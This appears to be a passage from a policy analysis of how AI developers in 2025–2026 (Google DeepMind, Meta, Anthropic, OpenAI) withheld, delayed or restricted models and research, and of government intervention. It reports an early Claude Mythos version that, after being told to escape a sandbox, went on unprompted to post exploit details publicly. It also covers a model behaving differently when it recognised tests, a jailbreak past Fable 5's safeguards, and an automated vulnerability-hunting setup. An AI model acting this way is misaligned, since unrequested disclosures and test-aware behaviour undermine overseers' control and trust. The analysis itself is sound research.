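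Keeping a new training method secret could improve safety by preserving the leading developer's lead, as Bostrom argued, but only if the developer spends the extra time on safety. A publication rule does not ensure that. Delaying a paper about a flaw in a competitor's model could also improve safety, because the competitor may need time to fix it, but the delay should end when the flaw is fixed.

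Safety is a poor explanation for suppressing evidence that Gemini performs badly. Customers and regulators need to know about a model's weaknesses, and attackers can rarely learn much from such results. If the scientists described these cases accurately, the company was protecting its reputation. But their accounts are anonymous, and the seven scientists may not have known the reasons for every decision.

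### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late safety report

A model card is a document that explains how a company built and tested a model. In late March 2025, Google released what it called its most capable model yet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the omission appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit.

At that summit, hosted by Britain and South Korea in 2024, Google and other companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government institutes had helped test them. Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release. One governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". A longer report followed in late June.

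In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They objected to the delay, the lack of detail on outside tests, and Google's refusal to confirm whether AISI, the British government's institute, had tested the model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

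The dispute was partly about whether a preview counts as a deployed model. Google had labelled the March version a preview and said that a detailed technical report would come with the final version. The lawmakers wanted it to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Their definition makes more sense for safety, because people can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product. The lawmakers also asked Google to set a timetable for future reports and name every outside tester, but they could not require any of these changes because the commitments were voluntary.

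Google may have tested the model thoroughly before March and been slow to write up the results. Even so, safety cannot explain the delay, since a summary of test results helps outsiders judge a model far more than it helps anyone copy or misuse it. Pressure to release quickly is a more likely cause. Hassabis had told the journalist Billy Perrigo in November 2022 that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", and Perrigo (2025) recalled the remark in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, a few weeks after the release.

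### Staff protests over military work

In 2014 DeepMind's founders had also got Google to promise not to use their technology for weapons or military purposes. In May 2024 nearly 200 employees signed an internal letter asking Google DeepMind to end its ties with military organisations. *Time* magazine revealed the letter that August. It reported that the signatories wanted the company to investigate whether armed forces were using its technology through Google's cloud service, cut off any that were, and create a new body to prevent such use. Employees told *Time* they had received no meaningful response.

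In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The post explaining the change, which Hassabis co-wrote, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. That April the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join a union. The letter had asked for a body that could enforce the 2014 promise, and without one Google was free to drop it.

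### Publication in 2026

In 2026 Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, written with Hassabis, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that Hassabis would become the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and would advise on models and research. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over and reports to Pichai. He oversees frontier research, the development of Gemini and the Gemini app, so a researcher who wants to publish something that might help a competitor works under the executive responsible for the product.

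In July the *Financial Times* reported that Google had disbanded the AlphaFold team as part of an overhaul of its research strategy, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. The laboratory still publishes a great deal. In September it released predictions of the effects of all nine billion possible single-letter mutations in the human genome, Fortune reported. It also publishes the weights of Gemma, a separate family of models with more than 900 million downloads. Google DeepMind has not said publicly whether the six-month embargo still applies.

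The company now gives safety more prominence with its newest biology systems. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs' *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) offers trusted researchers access to the latest systems for designing vaccines and other countermeasures. Isomorphic has set up a unit to use IsoDDE for governments and nonprofits during outbreaks. Restricting a powerful biological tool to approved users is a reasonable precaution, and it also protects Isomorphic's business.

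Outsiders could distinguish safety motives from competitive ones if they saw which papers the company delays. Suppose one paper describes a cheaper way to train Gemini and another a way to remove the safeguards from any company's model. Reviewers concerned with safety would hold the second paper longer, while reviewers concerned with competition would hold the first. The reviewers' written reasons would be more direct evidence, provided they wrote them before anyone complained. An independent auditor could read the reasons and the papers without publishing either, but Google would have to give the auditor access.

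## Meta: open Llama, closed Muse Spark, and open weights again

Mark Zuckerberg founded and runs Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Unlike DeepMind's founders, who never regained control of their laboratory from Google, he has kept control of his company. He holds about 60 per cent of the shareholders' votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each, so he can elect or replace every director. Meta published the weights of its Llama models from 2023 to 2025. It kept their successor, Muse Spark, closed in April 2026, then published the weights of a later version in October.

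### From Llama to Muse Spark

Meta announced the first Llama in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, someone posted them on the forum 4chan. Every approved researcher had a complete copy, so any one of them could share it, and Meta could not disable the copies. That July, Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence, including most businesses.

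| Date | Model | Who could get the weights from Meta |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Approved researchers |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Anyone who accepted the licence |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Anyone who accepted the licence |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Anyone who accepted the licence |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Anyone |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Nobody |
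| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Anyone who accepted the licence |

In *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg (2024) called the largest Llama 3.1 model the first open model at the frontier and argued that openness made AI safer. He expected outside scrutiny to reduce accidental harm. TIME reported that he relied on governments and companies with more computing power to limit deliberate misuse by policing less sophisticated attackers. He thought judgments of harm should start with whether a model helped people do more damage than a web search would. He also had a business reason for openness, since Meta did not make its money by selling access to models and so lost little by giving them away.

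In a podcast interview that April, Zuckerberg had said Meta would not publish a model's weights if its abilities had changed qualitatively and publishing the weights seemed irresponsible.

Llama 4 was a disappointment. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, critics alleged that its training data contained answers to the tests used to rate it. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data. It made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer and head of a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta offered some recruits hundreds of millions of dollars. At the end of July, Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* that Zuckerberg was citing the risks of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as a reason for caution.

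### Why Meta kept Muse Spark closed

At first, Muse Spark was available only through Meta's app and website, except to a few customers with early API access. Wang later told Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly in biology. Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*, which quotes the interview, adds that he thought rival laboratories were having the same problem.

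Meta published its evidence on 28 April, 20 days after the launch, in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. The report rates the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. The rating means Meta could not rule out that the unprotected model would substantially help with an attack, for example by enabling a small group with moderate skills to make a known weapon. Muse Spark scored well above human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting.

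Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added systems to detect persistent misuse, and monitored what users did over time. It judged the remaining risk acceptable. But Meta could not have monitored downloaded copies. The testers had also assumed that users would not have the weights, so they did not try retraining the model for harmful uses, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. If Meta had published the weights in April, it would have taken a risk it had not measured.

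Some of Meta's figures weaken the safety argument, however. The testers compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on the steps that usually stop an attacker. The best open model scored 56 on biological threats, against 50 for Muse Spark, and both scored 92 on carrying out an attack. Muse Spark led only on chemical threats, by 67 to 53. Judging by these scores, someone planning a biological attack could already get about as much help from an open model as from Muse Spark. But the scores come from the version of Muse Spark that Meta had trained to refuse, so they may understate what the model could do after an attacker removed its refusals.

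Meta's commercial reasons for secrecy had also grown. On a general ability index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing service, the two Llama 4 models had scored 18 and 13. Muse Spark scored 52, which put it among the five best models in the world, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Competitors therefore had much more reason to copy it than Llama 4. Meta also needed to start earning back its spending on researchers and data centres. It has since begun selling access to its models, so the business argument Zuckerberg made in 2024 no longer applies. Investors did not seem to object to the change in policy. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported a 6 per cent rise in Meta's shares.

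Either safety or commercial advantage could explain why Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April, because a more capable model is more dangerous to publish and also more valuable to keep. Wang said at the launch that Meta planned to open future versions, and how Meta later did so is better evidence of its priorities.

### What had changed by October

Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer with one graphics card. Meta made it by distillation, which here meant training it on the outputs of a larger model, Muse Spark. On the same day, Meta promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Earlier in the year it had refused to publish Muse Spark's weights because of safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*.

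Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. It runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with up to a terabyte of memory between them. Few hobbyists own such equipment, but a small company or a criminal group could buy it.

Meta gave the model extra safety training for use outside the controls on Meta's own services, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) (roughly, "Meta makes Muse Spark available to download and run locally"). How much this helps depends on which safeguards still work after the model is downloaded. In April, Meta had credited Muse Spark's refusals to filtered training data, training to refuse, and guardrails on the service. Published weights come without the guardrails, and fine-tuning can remove the refusals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models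 ever be safe?*, noted that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards appeared soon after its release. Filtering is harder to undo, but Muse Spark had apparently reached "high risk" despite it. Extra safety training is therefore a weak reason to reach a different verdict six months later.

Meta also said that the model had passed release criteria derived from its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, Mint reported. Meta's earlier *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April, allows the company to deploy a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" in the setting where people will use it. A model could meet that standard as a hosted service, which Meta can monitor, but fail it if Meta published the weights, because attackers who can afford to retrain the model could then do so.

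The licence has little to do with safety. Financial Express's *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before it sells access to the model. DeepSeek lets anyone sell access to its open models. Meta's condition keeps cloud companies from earning money from its work without an agreement, but it wouldn't stop someone from using the model to build a weapon, because they wouldn't need to sell access.

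Three days before publishing Muse Spark Open, Meta announced two stronger closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it said could compete with the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Once Meta had Wonder to sell, it gave up much less by publishing the older model. The whole sequence best fits a policy of selling the newest model and giving away a version of the previous one.

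Such a policy also has some safety value. Meta had six months to watch people use and misuse Muse Spark before it gave up control of a later version, much as OpenAI had used the gaps between its GPT-2 releases. In September Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed Muse's launch by several months for safety and security checks. He gave this example while arguing that AI companies already have strong incentives to be careful, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If his account is right, Meta accepted a commercial cost for safety, but the delay concerned the launch, not the later decision to publish weights.

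### Chinese models as the baseline

Meta said that Muse Spark Open was about as good as the leading Chinese open-weight models, and better in some cases, according to an AFP report in ETV Bharat, *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). If so, the overall marginal risk of the release was low, because anyone who wanted a free model for ordinary work could already download a similar one. Results on individual skills were mixed. In Meta's own comparison, Muse Spark Open scored lower than Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on a coding test (76.4 to 85) but higher on a test of choosing and using software tools.

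A general score is poor evidence of how useful a model is for weapons, because it averages many skills and an attacker may need only one. In April, GPT-5.4 ranked above Muse Spark on the Artificial Analysis index, but Meta's figures from that month show Muse Spark scoring 87 on ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in laboratory procedures, and GPT-5.4 scoring 78. Muse Spark was much weaker at hacking than you would expect from its overall rank. It solved 65 per cent of a standard set of problems, while Anthropic had reported 93 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 on a slightly smaller set.

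A better comparison would retrain Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3 to be as harmful as possible, then give both the same tests in biology and hacking. Meta's April assessment did not include such retraining. Meta also postponed a full study of whether the model could help experts create new biological weapons until a later deployment called for one. Publishing the weights is a deployment of that kind, and in its framework Meta commits to updating a model's safety report when the model moves from closed use to an open release. AISI's tests of open-weight models came out in mid-2026, too early to include Muse Spark Open.

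Using Chinese models as the baseline also conflicts with Meta's April framework, which covers harms that people could not already cause "with existing tools and resources but without access to general-purpose AI". That baseline does not rise when rivals release new models. Meta does compare each new model with similar ones, but under its own definition it could not call a weapon-making ability harmless just because Kimi K3 had it too. Zuckerberg's 2024 comparison with web searches was also fairly strict, because a model that outperforms experts at troubleshooting may be able to diagnose a failed experiment from a description of it, which search results cannot do.

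Now that the weights of Muse Spark Open are available, outside researchers can improve the evidence by examining the model's internal computations as well as its answers. They could study whether it recognises when it is being tested, since a model that does may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, found that the original Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta found signs that this changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous abilities.

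### Concentrated power and competition with China

Zuckerberg made his political case for open weights in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August. He argued that no single superintelligent system could be good for everybody because people want incompatible things, so safety would have to come from many people having systems that check one another. He wrote that a person with the only superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but that justice would be fairer than it is today if everyone had one.

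The analogy works well where both sides can answer each other, as in court, and it has some support in cybersecurity. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, closed models such as Claude Opus treated its attack logs as potentially malicious. Hugging Face instead analysed them with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model it could run on its own machines, according to The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*. But this means defenders already had a capable open model before Meta published Muse Spark Open.

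Biology is the hardest case for Zuckerberg's argument, because a disease can spread much faster than people can develop and distribute a vaccine. He called for humility about this risk because there were few precedents, and wrote that if harmful examples emerged, "we should adjust our strategy". But if someone used published weights in an attack, Meta could only be more careful with the next model. Zuckerberg also wanted governments to restrict dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. Both are sensible, but Meta cannot make either happen before it releases a model.

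Zuckerberg's other main argument was competition with China. Alibaba's Qwen, Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM were widely seen as the leading open-weight models, according to the AFP report in ETV Bharat. He thought delaying American releases by even a month could help foreign developers get ahead. He opposed restricting Chinese open models, saying this would leave Americans with worse AI. He wanted the United States to compete by loosening its rules on training data and distillation.

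This is a good reason for an American company to offer a strong open model, but it does not make any particular model safe. Chinese developers can also use published weights. Wang expects them to use Muse Spark Open and thinks that would be good, because he wants the centre of open AI development to be in the United States. Meta's October release probably did little to reduce America's lead, since by Meta's own account the leading Chinese open models were already at a similar level to the one it published. Releasing Wonder's weights would be a harder test of the same argument.

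Critics also questioned whether Meta's plan would spread power at all. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quoted Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, who agreed that open AI was important for defence but said only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems it had designed. It also quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who pointed out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

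Zuckerberg wrote that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Meta is not quite doing that, because it offers Wonder to customers through an API. But those customers still depend on Meta's permission, and people with only the published weights have a weaker model.

Özcan and colleagues objected in 2025 that developers alone decide whether to publish weights, with no shared standard for doing so. They noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models about as capable as gpt-oss without comparable safety evaluations. In July 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Zuckerberg preferred to give the US government early versions of models during training and opposed a fixed review period for every release.

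### What directors and staff can influence

Zuckerberg acknowledged in his essay that he should not be the only person deciding how Meta deploys superintelligence. He said the company was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model met them. Under the April framework, the board had only general oversight of compliance. Wang and the director of alignment and risk were the main people who decided Muse Spark's risk level, and deployment required Wang's approval.

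The directors' new power is weaker than that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Zuckerberg did not say what would happen if Meta's directors found that a model had failed. If they tried to stop a release he wanted, he could use his votes to replace them. They could still resign or object publicly, which might hurt Meta because it wants Washington to trust it with looser rules. Mint's report on Muse Spark Open mentions Meta's release criteria but no decision by the directors.

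Regardless of Zuckerberg's votes, the European Commission can require assessments before a release and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. European law exempts truly open-source models from some documentation, but not if they pose systemic risks. Meta has refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Yann LeCun, who set up Meta's AI research laboratory in 2013 and became its chief AI scientist, was the company's best-known advocate of openness. His public arguments for open models matched company policy as long as Zuckerberg agreed with them. The 2025 reorganisation put Wang above him, and LeCun left at the end of that year to start his own company. After he left, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model and then returned to open weights.

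Safety staff may have had more influence on the April decision. If Wang's account is accurate, their tests helped persuade Meta to withhold the weights of a model it might otherwise have published. They would have less influence if executives disagreed with them. Meta said in April that it was developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, confidentially or anonymously, with protection from retaliation. The reports would go to an internal governance team, the director of alignment and risk, and the chief AI officer, so an employee who objected to a release would be complaining partly to the executive who had approved it.

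## Claude Mythos: a model limited to selected organisations

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had trained. It offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The next day, Meta launched Muse Spark, a closed model that anyone could use through its app. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a similar model to the public. Three days later, an order from the US government led it to switch that model off.

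### What the model could do

Anthropic was worried mainly about attacks on software. An attacker needs a vulnerability (a flaw in a program) and an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). Earlier Claude models were much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic was most concerned about the new model's ability to turn flaws into parts of an exploit and join those parts into a complete attack.

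*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers searched software for flaws. They put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet and asked the model, in one paragraph, to find a vulnerability. They gave each copy of the model a different file to focus on, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws, and each copy ran the program to check its guesses. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They found several dozen flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely.

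The improvement in writing exploits was larger still. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's main report on the model, explains that the test left out some of the browser's defences and that almost every success relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

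In outside tests, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other frontier model had done. But it failed against a simulated industrial system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs). AISI concluded that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

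Anthropic did not specifically train the model to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other companies that build better programming models will probably get better hacking models too. The researchers expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but think attackers could benefit first if companies release them carelessly.

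### Who got access and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

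Anthropic relied more on vetting these users than on blocking their requests. Its classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of misuse, flagged suspicious requests but let them through. This was because someone testing a system's defences asks for much the same help as someone attacking it. If a partner's employee misused the model, Anthropic might detect it and cut off access, but it would not have prevented the first attempt.

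No written rule required Anthropic to withhold the model. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. This left the decision to Anthropic's leaders, whom the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust reportedly advised on the rollout. The leaders could act before the model crossed any formal threshold, but the policy had no criteria for when a wider release would be safe.

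The restriction applied only to outsiders. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. In one test, researchers told an early version to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the person running the test. It did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites.

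Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed the danger that the model would act harmfully on its own initiative. It left out risks from external use because few outsiders had access, yet rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was more capable than its predecessors, and staff were letting it work with less supervision. Keeping a model from the public does little to reduce this kind of risk while the company uses it heavily.

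### What Anthropic published

The system card ran to 244 pages. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never published one for a model it was not selling commercially. By contrast, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card a year earlier. In its risk report, Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which it thought would be unacceptable for more capable models.

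Anthropic removed some passages from the public risk report, either to prevent misuse or to protect commercial secrets. It gave its technical staff the full text and said that some outside reviewers would also see it. It planned to ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a useful check because a company might otherwise use safety as an excuse to hide embarrassing results.

More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues published hashes of some of their findings instead of the details. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It doesn't reveal the contents, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. This makes it hard for Anthropic to invent a discovery later, but it doesn't show in the meantime that a flaw is serious. Outside contractors hired by Anthropic checked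 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of them.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic widened access in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more organisations |
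| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general release; Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both new models after a US government order |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for three tiers of access |

The organisations added in June came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

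Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Classifiers check whether each request to Fable 5 concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or is an attempt to copy the model by distillation. If so, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. In Mythos 5, Anthropic lifts some of these safeguards, depending on who is using it. Glasswing partners got it without the hacking restrictions, and Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry restrictions for selected biologists.

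Suppose a hospital's programmer asks Fable 5 to tidy up the appointments system, and it does. If the programmer then asks how to break in through the login page, Opus 4.8 takes over. A Glasswing partner who sends the same request to Mythos 5 gets an answer from the stronger model. Anthropic can maintain this arrangement only while it keeps the weights to itself.

Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, so they also catch many harmless requests. A universal jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards that works for a whole range of forbidden tasks. Participants in an external bug bounty searched for one for more than 1,000 hours without success, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests, which somewhat reduces those customers'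 privacy.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet developed safeguards strong enough for general release. Only a week later, it described Fable 5's safeguards as robust enough. The breadth of the blocking may explain part of the change. Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but it released Fable 5 with safeguards that it admitted were imprecise.

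### The export-control order

On the evening of Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk. However, Anthropic made the comparison itself, and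 the government did not give details of its concern in its letter.

The order was also poorly matched to the problem, because a method of getting past Fable 5's safeguards has little bearing on Mythos 5, which vetted users already had without the hacking restrictions. The government may have worried more broadly about foreigners using such a capable model, but in that case the Amazon report was not the main issue. The order took the stronger model away from people who were using it to repair software.

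Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop all frontier developers from releasing new models. It also repeated its view that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a transparent and fair process. The order did not follow such a process, since it took effect at once and left Anthropic to work out what had prompted it.

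As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but interfered more often with ordinary coding. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June after the company agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its models and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce". Some European lawmakers described Washington's power to shut off access as a "kill switch" and called for Europe to have its own AI.

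### GPT-5.6 and licensing without a licence

OpenAI met a similar obstacle in June, when two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began a preview with about 20 companies on 26 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had expected it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

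OpenAI's tests of GPT‑5.6 Sol gave less alarming results than Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the model's three versions, found flaws and parts of exploits in two browsers but did not produce a complete working attack unaided. OpenAI rated it below "Critical", the top level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. The company accepted the limits as the quickest way to a wider release, but argued that such a process should not "become the long-term default". *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared the model for general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

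Formally, this was voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had called for a framework under which companies could choose to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before a broader release. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its limits as voluntary, in contrast to the order against Anthropic. But OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, so it had good reason to think that refusing could have worse consequences than a two-week delay.

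The objection that this amounts to licensing is therefore strong. A licensing law would normally set out criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal, and OpenAI had none of these. The best reply is that officials had only just begun building a system for testing models, and that a short preview is a modest precaution against a capable hacking tool. The executive order gave them until August to set up the process for assessing such models. But it classified that process, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether the government has delayed a model because of its hacking ability or for another reason.

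### How much time withholding bought

Fable 5 became generally available on 9 June, 63 days after the restricted release of Mythos Preview on 7 April. The research group Epoch AI tracks how far open models trail closed ones on its page *Open-weight models*, which put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. The 63 days between the two releases are roughly a third of that gap.

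If Fable 5 had been released without safeguards, the defenders' lead would have lasted only 63 days. As long as its safeguards hold, attackers cannot use its full hacking ability, and the lead lasts until somebody releases an equally capable model without safeguards. Counting from 7 April, Epoch AI's estimate puts that release between early October and early November 2026, and AISI's estimate of four to seven months puts it between early August and early November. Both estimates are based on earlier models, and Mythos Preview was a larger advance than usual, so open models may have taken longer to match it.

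| Starting on 7 April 2026 | Days | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Release of Fable 5 | 63 | 9 June |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | 80 | 26 June |
| Anthropic's 90-day disclosure deadline | 90 | 6 July |
| The same deadline with a 45-day extension | 135 | 20 August |
| Epoch AI's gap for open-weight models | 183 to 214 | 7 October to 7 November |

Anthropic cannot extend this lead by keeping its own model closed for longer. Closed competitors can shorten it if their safeguards fail, and they were catching up faster than open ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploit-writing while using about a third as much output. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had made restricting such abilities pointless. He is right that a permanent restriction would fail, but a delay of a few months can still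 be valuable if defenders use the time.

Anthropic's disclosure deadlines could leave users little time to install fixes. Anthropic gives a software maintainer up to 135 days after a report before it publishes the details, more than twice the 63 days. A maintainer who learned of a flaw on 7 April and took all of that time would finish on 20 August. On Epoch AI's estimate, users would then have seven to eleven weeks to install the fix before open models catch up. If the flaw were reported in July and the maintainer took the full 135 days, open models would catch up before the fix was ready.

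Users also have to install fixes quickly, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that in one test Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public Windows flaw. Epoch AI found that Z.AI's GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working exploits, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

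### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By early June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own and other important software. Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Help Net Security reports that these scans found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them rated high or critical. Anthropic and six security firms had checked 1,752 of the high or critical issues and found that more than 90 per cent were real.

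Repairs went much more slowly. According to The Next Web, reviewers had by then confirmed 1,094 of the open-source flaws as high or critical in severity, and maintainers had patched 97. Even if all 97 patches were for confirmed serious flaws, less than 9 per cent of those flaws had been fixed. Somebody has to check each report, contact the maintainer, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and get users to install it. Mythos Preview can help with the fix, but many open-source projects have few people to review it.

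Large companies were better able to act on the model's findings. Anthropic reported in May that a Palo Alto Networks release had included more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Oracle also moved from quarterly to monthly patches. So the restriction helped most where a company had engineers ready to fix the flaws, and much less where the software depended on a small project.

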